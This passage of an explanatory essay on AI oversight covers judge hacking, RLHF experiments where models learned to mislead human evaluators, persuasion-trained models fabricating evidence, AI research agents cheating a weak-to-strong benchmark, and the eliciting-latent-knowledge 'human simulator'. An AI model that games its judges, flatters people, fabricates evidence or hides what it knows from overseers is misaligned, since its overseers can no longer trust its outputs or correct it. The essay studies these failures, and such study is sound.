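This happens partly because she is worse at checking new work and partly because the AI makes more mistakes in it. Even if she caught 95 per cent of errors in new and familiar work alike, new work would account for 40 per cent of the errors she missed, though it makes up only a tenth of the outputs.

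She would also have trouble noticing the problem, because measuring her false acceptance rate requires outputs with known answers, and most of these will be familiar work. Such a test would put her rate at about 5 per cent, although it is 50 per cent on the new work.

New work isn't always harder to check, though. Lean's kernel checks an unfamiliar proof by the same rules as a familiar one. An answer can also be new to the overseer but routine for the AI, such as an answer about the tax rules of a country she has never visited. She would catch few of the mistakes in such an answer, but the AI may not make many.

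### When right answers are rare

On a hard problem, an AI may propose thousands of candidates before it finds a right one. If right candidates always pass the overseer's check, the chance that an accepted candidate is right is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the share of candidates that are right and q is her false acceptance rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that q is 1 per cent, as in the example of an AI that trains on its own discoveries. If one candidate in ten is right, an accepted candidate has a 92 per cent chance of being right. If only one in 1,000 is right, the chance falls to 9 per cent, because out of 100,000 candidates she would accept 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones.

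Her check is equally good in both cases, since her approval always multiplies the odds by 100. Going from 0.1 to 9 per cent is a large improvement, but most people would want better odds before taking a new drug. To get back to 92 per cent, she would have to accept only about one wrong candidate in 11,000. A proof checker can manage this, but it is hard to imagine a human reviewer doing it. An approval is therefore least reliable when right answers are hardest to find, unless the check's false acceptance rate is almost zero.

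A more capable AI can help by proposing a larger share of correct candidates, but the overseer can't easily tell whether it has done so. More candidates would also pass her check if the AI had only become better at fooling her.

### Training on a judge's approval

So far the false acceptance rate has been fixed, but training can raise it. Suppose an AI makes 100 attempts at a hard question (these figures are invented too). Twenty are right, 20 are wrong but convincing, and 60 are plainly wrong. The judge accepts the 40 that look right, and training makes answers like those more common. If the plainly wrong answers disappear and the other two kinds stay equally common, the judge will accept every answer, and half of them will be wrong. Her false acceptance rate will have risen from 25 to 100 per cent, with no change in her standards.

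Accuracy has also risen from 20 to 50 per cent, so some of the progress she sees is real. If a question were so hard that the AI never found a right answer, there would be no real progress, because the only answers to reinforce would be convincing wrong ones.

This makes accepting wrong answers worse than rejecting right ones. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), systematically rejecting right answers tends to delay an AI's learning, whereas accepting wrong answers in ways the AI can exploit may stop its progress or make its performance collapse.

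An AI could exploit people's preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research showing that human evaluators tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. That fault was obvious enough for people to notice, but an AI that learned to make subtle mistakes convincing would be harder to catch.

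Rewarding only persuasion makes things worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on games in which one AI tries to change another's belief using a fixed set of evidence. Models rewarded only for the change in belief fabricated more evidence. The researchers could detect the fabrications because they had the full list of real evidence, which an overseer usually doesn't have.

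### Did human feedback teach models to mislead people?

The best-known experiment on this question turned out to have serious faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared language models before and after a standard form of training on human feedback. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. In the other, a model wrote programs. The researchers had noticed that people test a program with only two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

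Then 35 people judged the answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes to read and run each one. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. The evaluators also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
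|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a story | general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators thought of but only 27 per cent of the full set, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was so tangled that the evaluators had to rely on their own tests instead of reading it.

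A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code had cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards never saw the story. So the AI could learn to make its answers sound correct, even though it mostly couldn't learn to answer correctly.

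Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, along with the reward. They didn't repeat the tests on people or repair the programming experiment, in which the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

The original researchers replied that they left the information out deliberately, because people often can't check a long document in the time they have. Many overseers do face that limit, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice, and a developer who wanted right answers would be very unlikely to hide the story from the model that had to answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people.

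It is better evidence about what happens when neither the AI nor its judge can find the truth. A bug caused that here, but a hard enough question could do the same. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions.

### Later experiments with AI judges

Newer experiments without these faults show much the same pattern, though with AI judges instead of people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but only about 20 per cent were right both before and after training. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, its accuracy improved slightly and it became no more lenient as a judge.

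Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. A model from the Llama family accepted 48 per cent of them before the training and 57 per cent after, and one from the Gemma family accepted 76 per cent before and 92 per cent after. A panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55 per cent, even though all three had to agree.

Zhou had made the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the model did write out its reasoning, it began with 84 per cent of its answers right, and acceptance ended up only about 9 points above accuracy. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right can rarely deceive its judge, and the danger is greatest on questions an AI usually gets wrong.

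Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one in front of it cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 per cent to 1.2 per cent. But this requires the judge to have the answer already, which is what Meno's dilemma says an overseer must have. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own could mark school mathematics very well, but it would reject a right answer to any problem it can't solve, so it would be no use for checking a new theorem.

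In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several judges, in 12 combinations. No combination raised accuracy on fresh problems by more than 4 percentage points, though the judges accepted more answers in every combination for which Wang recorded acceptance. In the worst combination, accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent while acceptance rose from 62 to 100 per cent. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about 5 points but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges alone don't explain the smaller model's lack of progress.

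One accepted answer was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly and then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Any overseer could catch this by doing the sum, but the judge was scoring the whole solution, and nearly all of it was right.

Better judges resisted for longer. By the end of training, the best one accepted about half of the wrong answers, compared with 76 to 99 per cent for the others. Wang found that the judge's skill predicted how badly the model fooled it, but saw little sign that the gap in ability between the two mattered as much, though 12 combinations were too few to be sure. This is mildly encouraging, because overseers can improve their own checking more easily than they can hold back the AI. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a relatively weak model, with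 enough training, could discover ways to fool much stronger judges.

These were mostly small models doing easy tasks, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Gemini on difficult mathematics. Adding a critic there delayed the problem but did not remove it.

### Should AI do the research on AI safety?

The dispute matters most for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Safely delegating this research to AI might solve problems that are too hard for people alone. But people who can't check the results might build a dangerous system because an AI assured them it was safe.

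In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the case for delegating. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. People can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and choose a smartphone they couldn't build. A programmer may overlook a bug in a large program, but she can confirm it quickly if an AI points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail.

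He thinks the same is true of research. Some proposals have flaws that people would miss on their own but could confirm if someone pointed them out. With good AI critics, people could reject these proposals and keep the rest. For harder proposals, the critics' objections would themselves need critics. Leike agreed that even the first step would get people very far.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Leike's talk cites the common belief that P and NP differ, but NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have quick checks by definition, so it can't show that other problems have them too. In some cases, checking is clearly harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Leike accepts that there are exceptions, such as cryptography, where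 encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but he doesn't think alignment research is one of them.

Wentworth's other argument is about how clients choose experts. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could have paid any doctor in Europe, but he had no good way to tell which of them, if any, knew how to prevent the disease. Similarly, a person who doesn't understand alignment can't pick the right proposal among plausible ones. Hiring another expert to pick for her doesn't solve the problem, because she has to pick that expert too. Wentworth thinks such a client has to learn some of the subject herself.

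Critics of this argument point out that clients often don't need to understand the work because they can see the result. John F. Kennedy couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but he would have known whether the astronauts had landed. Louis XV's problem was that nobody yet ran proper medical trials. This reply is good for rockets and vaccines but much weaker for alignment, because a safe system and an unsafe one waiting for a better opportunity may behave identically until it is too late.

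Leike himself raises a similar objection, that an AI would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but have a fundamental flaw. He answers that if alignment research weren't easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would struggle even without AI. They couldn't convince colleagues of a good idea, and would have to wait for them to think of it independently.

That argument shows that people can check some alignment research. But colleagues mostly want to be right, so their work is easier to check than the work of an AI trained to win approval. A reviewer might catch most of her colleagues' honest mistakes and still accept a large share of the AI's wrong proposals, because thousands of rounds of training have selected for proposals that look right to reviewers.

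*Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* paraphrases Wentworth's worry that if human feedback only trains AI systems to do what looks good, researchers may wrongly conclude that they have solved alignment. The post replies that whether AIs learn to deceive people is an empirical question. The experiments so far suggest that the answer depends heavily on whether the AI can find the truth at all. When the repaired model had the whole story, it mostly learned to answer correctly.

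The two sides are closer than they sound. Wentworth accepts that people can delegate more as they come to understand more, and Leike says a core difficulty is knowing which tasks people can trust an assistant with. Leike also doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good, and that doubt applies to the official's plan for public services too. They disagree mainly about how much alignment research people can check now, and so about whether to start by delegating it or by studying it.

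### Finding a flaw without the answer

Leike's case depends on how well people and AI critics can find flaws. He suggests measuring this by taking a real answer, inserting a subtle flaw, and showing evaluators either the original or the altered version. That way, the experimenters know of at least one flaw without knowing everything about the right answer. In an experiment of this kind, people who had AI-written critiques found more flaws in summaries, though Leike called the effect subtle. The method measures only how well people find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to insert.

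In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection of right and wrong solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, with notes on the errors. They asked AI models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, how. On a set of medical questions, the best model described the error correctly in 80 per cent of flawed solutions, while a clinician working alone did so in 34 per cent. An overseer might therefore do better to ask an AI than a doctor, though several clinicians together would probably have done better than one clinician alone.

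An overseer can detect that a solution is wrong without being able to identify the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at describing the flaw. An overseer who rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons will score well on a test, but she has less reason to expect the same success with a new kind of error.

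The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40 per cent of them and human experts in 26 per cent, though the experts often disagreed with each other about what the fault was. People and models both seem to find errors more easily when the conclusion is wrong. This is a problem for checking research, where a conclusion can look correct even when the experiment behind it doesn't support it.

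Some direct evidence supports Meno's side. OpenAI's o3 found the first error in 69 per cent of flawed solutions to the science questions, the highest rate of any model tested. When Recchia and colleagues also gave it the correct solution, it found 79 per cent. Already having the answer seems to make checking easier, although the difference could partly be chance, and o3 still found most of the errors without it.

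### Research that outsiders can't check

AI systems already carry out whole research projects, from choosing a question to writing the paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems to see what a reviewer could inspect. Most of them do computer science, including research on AI, so their work should be among the easiest to check. The developers of 83 per cent of the systems had released the code. Only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a particular run, and only 38 per cent had described any method for checking that a result was new.

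Without those records, a reviewer can't tell whether a system ran one experiment that worked or ran 50 and reported the best. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. Nine of the systems could run experiments and act on the results without a person. Only one had an outside check on its results built into that loop, and that system predates research agents based on language models. The other systems' findings may still be true, but an overseer who has only the paper must judge it largely by how it reads.

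AI can sometimes catch errors that human reviewers miss. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes an AI research agent that found a flaw in a published proof about protecting private data. The agent's counterexample has just three items, so a person can check it far more easily than the original proof. This is the kind of help Leike has in mind. But Kulkarni warns that panels of AI reviewers, like human ones, make research more reliable without guaranteeing that it is correct.

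### Sending fewer wrong proofs to experts

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the problem that right answers are rare. If experts have to read every candidate that passes an AI's check, the check should reject as many wrong candidates as possible while losing almost none of the right ones. Making the check stricter isn't enough, because it could also reject the few right candidates that a hard search is meant to find.

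Their method, OSVerify, gives the search for errors and the judgment of them to separate steps:

1. An AI splits a solution into parts, then splits those parts again, and looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part.
2. A second AI, the validator, takes each suggested error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to ruin the solution. It does this many times and counts the verdicts.
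3. The method rejects the solution if the validator confirms any error often enough.

Like Leike's example of the bug, this relies on the idea that confirming a named error is easier than finding one. The researchers tested the idea on research-level mathematics. In effect, they gave an AI pairs of cases and measured how often it ranked the bad one as worse. It did so 68 per cent of the time for whole solutions and 90 per cent of the time for specific suggested errors.

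With at most 5 per cent of correct solutions rejected, OSVerify would leave experts with 46 per cent fewer wrong solutions to read, on average, than asking the same AI for repeated verdicts on the whole solution. Training the validator raised this reduction to 57 per cent. The researchers chose the pass marks using the correct solutions in the test itself, so the reduction could be smaller on new problems.

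They also ran it with stronger models on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical preprints. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed and human experts then confirmed. The main results survived after corrections. In another trial, it helped an AI system prove three open conjectures by rejecting failed attempts, and experts confirmed the final proofs. Nobody had these results beforehand, so checks without a proof assistant can evidently work on some new answers too.

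The savings were smallest on the research-level problems. There, repeated verdicts rejected 36 per cent of wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 58 per cent, so it still accepted 42 per cent. If one candidate in ten were right, experts would have to read about five solutions for each right one they found with OSVerify, compared with seven with repeated verdicts. If one in 1,000 were right, the figures would be about 440 and 675. More computation helps only up to a point, because the validator can't confirm an error that nobody has suggested, and an AI is presumably least likely to suggest the kinds of error it has never seen.

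## What can an overseer rely on where no direct check exists?

For some outputs, an overseer has no proof checker, no critic who can point to a flaw and no expert who knows more than the AI. She may still have indirect evidence, such as contradictions between the AI's answers or how well its earlier answers turned out.

### Answers that have to agree

Suppose an AI tells an official that a new bus network has a 60 per cent chance of shortening journeys. Later, answering a separate question, it gives a 60 per cent chance that the network won't shorten them. The official knows nothing about bus networks, but she can tell that at least one figure is wrong because the two should add up to 100 per cent, though she can't tell which.

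In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions like this in systems that people can't easily judge. One was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the board has no pawns and nobody can castle, turning or mirroring it doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25. In one position from a real game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move. Once Black had made that move, Leela put the chance at zero, so even a beginner could see from the two numbers that something was wrong.

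The language models of the time did worse. When GPT-4 forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but in 11 per cent of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

A contradiction between answers proves that at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can still be false. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecaster who says "50 per cent" to everything passes several checks. That forecaster fails others, because if rain has a 50 per cent chance, and a late train has a 50 per cent chance given rain, the chance of both must be 25 per cent, not 50. But a forecaster who answered every question as if a carefully plotted novel were true could pass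 every check and still be wrong about nearly everything.

More consistent forecasters have often been more accurate too. Paleka and colleagues compared models' forecasts with what later happened. Failures on the rain-and-train kind of check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that passed it more often tended to be slightly less accurate.

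Consistency becomes weaker evidence once developers train for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks, or more accurate. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make its verdict on a set of rules consistent with its verdicts on the individual rules. Its contradictions fell sharply, but it then answered "yes" to almost every full set.

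### A record on questions she can check

An overseer can't check a forecast about next month until next month, but she can check how the AI's earlier forecasts turned out. If it has given 1,000 events an 80 per cent chance and about 800 of them have happened, she has good reason to take its next 80 per cent forecast seriously.

But an overseer never gets to see some outcomes. If a court jails a suspect because an AI predicts that he will reoffend, nobody finds out whether he would have done so if released. If the official replaces the city's trams, she will learn what the buses cost but not what the trams would have cost. A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse frightens customers into withdrawing their money.

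Even a perfect record on questions an overseer can check doesn't guarantee that an AI will do as well on those she can't. The AI might give its best answers only when somebody could catch a mistake. This could happen without any plan to deceive, if training punished errors on checkable questions and rewarded convincing answers on the rest.

The overseer can do better if the AI can't tell the two kinds of question apart. She could have it commit to 500 answers, then pick 20 at random and spend months investigating them. Random checking helps with answers that take a lot of work to check, but not with answers that nobody could check with any amount of work, since those can never be among the 20.

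Even an AI with nothing to hide may not carry its skill from one kind of task to another. "Easy-to-hard generalisation" is the hope that it will. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a simple truth detector on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then using it on solutions to school mathematics problems. They also tried methods that need no correct answers. None of the methods worked reliably when the researchers made the data more like what an overseer would face.

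### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model might learn the right lesson from a teacher that is often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The small model played the part of a human overseer. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

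(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong "student" models on labels from weaker "teacher" models. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the strong model would have scored 90 with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was no better than GPT-2, a model from 2019. It came close to GPT-3.5's level when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. It even got some hard problems right that the teacher had got wrong. But simple training on weak labels fell far short of the strong model's full ability, so the researchers warned that training on human feedback might work poorly for superhuman models.

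The usual explanation is that the student can already do most of the task, and the teacher's labels only show it which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this as drawing out latent knowledge. If the errors in the labels are random, a good student could still work out what the labels were meant to be, but if the same error keeps recurring, it might learn the error instead. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) says that some theories rely on stopping the student's training before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors, but argues that a student can also outperform its teacher in other ways.

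Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap after a week. The nine copies recovered 97 per cent after five more days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming. However, it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

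The experiment shows that good methods exist for these tasks, but the search for them depended on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the copies could submit unlimited attempts and have them scored against the correct labels. An overseer without those labels can't run the same search on her own problem. She would have to use a method that worked elsewhere, and the trial with Sonnet suggests that it might not work for her.

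The copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student choose that answer. The researchers caught this because they could still follow what the copies had done, but Anthropic warns that AI research might eventually become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. A strong model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's, and could then learn to repeat the person's mistakes.

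### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the owner approves the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look just as good.

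To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the fake, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions using whatever the predictor has worked out. The owner trains it on simple cases in which she is sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator answers with what the predictor knows, put in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

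| What happens | What the owner believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | it is there | it is there | it is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | it is gone | it is gone | it is gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | it is there | it is gone | it is there |

If she trains the reporter on cases like the first two, both versions get every answer right, so she approves both and can't tell them apart. Adding cases like the third makes things worse, because she would mark "it is there" as correct and penalise the translator for telling the truth. The same happens whenever she makes an ordinary mistake.

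A more careful owner could install more cameras and catch more thieves, but her approval would still depend on what she believed, and the simulator would only have to predict those beliefs. So if answers are judged only by her approval, an accurate simulator can never do worse than an honest reporter. This is a sharper form of Meno's problem, because the AI has the answer and the owner still can't tell whether the AI is giving it to her.

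Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already models the vault. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and this argument doesn't rule out that training would produce the simulator instead.

Some evidence from real models suggests the worry is reasonable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which models first saw examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They were then tested on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model should do well if it had learned from the examples to pick out claims that are true, and badly if it had learned to pick out claims that sound true. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between the two,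 so more training didn't steadily help.

### Looking for the truth inside the model

If approval can't separate the two reporters, researchers might find the truth by looking inside the model. One method gives the model a claim followed by "yes", then the same claim followed by "no", and records its internal numbers each time. It then looks for a pattern in those numbers that takes opposite values in the two cases, as truth should, so nobody has to know which claims are true.

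A related method trains a model on its own labels, chosen to be consistent and to help predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this worked as well as training on correct labels for three tasks, including checking school mathematics. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the supervision comes from the model's original training on text. That seems right, and it means the method can draw out only what the model has already learned.

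Unfortunately, negating a claim often changes whether a conservative would agree with it, as well as whether it is true. Canavan and colleagues used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most of their methods found the leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Whether the owner would believe a claim also tends to change when the claim is negated. A human simulator could therefore be perfectly consistent, since the owner doesn't believe both that the diamond is there and that it is gone.

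They also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would assign high confidence to the mathematics and low confidence to the politics, but the methods they tested didn't reliably do this. An official who asked whether a plan was fair might get a confident answer to a question the model couldn't settle. Combining several methods helped in some cases but didn't solve the problem.

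### What the text leaves out

Most overseers can see only a model's text, not its internals. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove that this limits what they can train a model to do. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study may exist, or the AI may have invented it. If checking would take more resources than the overseer has, she sees the same text and gives the same reward in both cases. Training on her rewards therefore can't teach the AI to answer when the study exists and admit ignorance when it doesn't.

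The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the overseer lacks the resources to make the check and that the text contains no clues to whether an answer is good, which is close to assuming the blind side of Meno's dilemma. In the experiments, the text did contain clues. Mason and Anand score a signal by the chance that it ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating long answers as suspicious scored 0.63. The models' statements of confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models expressed the most confidence when they were making things up. Mason and Anand present this as a failure, but an overseer who knew about it could trust the less confident answers more and score between 0.64 and 0.72.

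Information from inside the model did somewhat better. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. An entropy signal scored 0.757 across four small models and 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without any checks, 75.8 per cent of responses were acceptable. Letting an overseer check 30 per cent of responses raised this to 87.6 per cent when length determined which ones to check, and to 90.2 per cent when entropy did.

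In that test, entropy only helped the overseer choose what to check. When she can't check an answer, she has to treat the entropy itself as evidence, and it can mislead her. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, since a model can produce "Smith et al., 2024" with little uncertainty. A model may also be quite certain what the overseer believes about the diamond, so a human simulator's false answer could have low entropy too. Mason and Anand leave open whether training could teach a model to fake the signal. They add that users of many leading models can no longer see the probabilities needed to calculate entropy, so an official may have to rely on the developer to measure them.

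### Working out what the overseer believed

Developers can still learn from an overseer's mistaken approval if they know what she mistakenly believed. In one experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. They sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball and appeared to be grasping it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the reward as approval of what the person thought had happened. If she believed the hand had grasped the ball, developers should conclude that she wanted it to grasp the ball, not just move in front of it.

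In Lang and Forré's model, a person scores a video by taking each feature she cares about, multiplying how strongly she believes it is present by how much she values it, and adding up the results. Suppose there are two features, "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball", and in every video so far she has believed that both are present or neither is. If she gives 10 points when she believes both are present, she might value holding at 10 and nearness at 0, or the other way round. Now suppose she believes that the hand in a new video is near the ball but not holding it, and she gives the video 0. She must then value nearness at 0 and holding at 10. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever her beliefs vary enough to separate the features in this way.

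It is hard to know what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly or even list the features she cares about. They show that a broader model can sometimes replace the true model of her beliefs if it can represent everything the true one could, and they suggest building it from an AI's internal concepts. The proposal is theoretical, and they haven't tested it.

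Even if developers learned what the overseer wants, they would still need to know whether a given output provides it. Rewarding a robot only for real grasps requires a way to tell whether it has actually grasped the ball. When a perfect fake hides whether a diamond is there, developers need to get the AI to report the information it has about the diamond.

### Trusting an AI as people trust a doctor

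People rely every day on experts whose work they can't judge. Philosophers disagree about what makes this reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think a listener needs ordinary evidence, such as past experience, that testimony is reliable. Anti-reductionists think someone's word can by itself justify a belief, and emphasise that people gain most of their knowledge as members of a community.

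*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on this work to say that a trustworthy source should be competent and should respond to the needs of the people who depend on it. There should also be some sign that lets them tell a good source from a bad one. Patients can use many such signs without knowing any medicine. A doctor has passed exams marked by people who knew the answers, she can lose her licence, and other doctors may notice if she is wrong.

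The most obvious thing an overseer can rely on is the AI's track record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument that someone who knows less should simply adopt the better source's verdict. Suppose an AI is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an official is right about 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 89 per cent of the time, so if the official overruled it, she would usually be replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

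Lange nevertheless thinks the overseer should weigh the AI's answer alongside her own reasons. AI systems rarely hesitate or show how they reached a conclusion, so people may assume the systems have already considered everything. On his account, she should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but not if the question is outside the area where people have validated the system, if it has shown bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if she knows something it probably didn't consider.

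These rules are sensible, but the first one excludes much of what this kind of trust was supposed to cover. People validate an AI by comparing its answers with correct ones, which nobody can do for answers that have no check. The overseer could define the area more broadly, as "transport" instead of "this kind of transport plan", but she would then be assuming that the AI's skill and honesty carry over to answers she can't check. Agreement from other sources may not help much either, since different AI models share many of their errors.

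Trust in people is also weakest where nobody can check. A driver can hear whether a mechanic has fixed the noise, but he may never know whether he needed the new part he paid for. He does at least know that mechanics want to be paid, that most don't like cheating people, and that some have been caught. The official knows much less about what an AI will do when nobody can catch it, particularly if its training rewarded answers that people liked. If its forecasts of waiting times have been right for years, she has good reason to believe the next one, but she has no such record for its judgment that the waits are fair.
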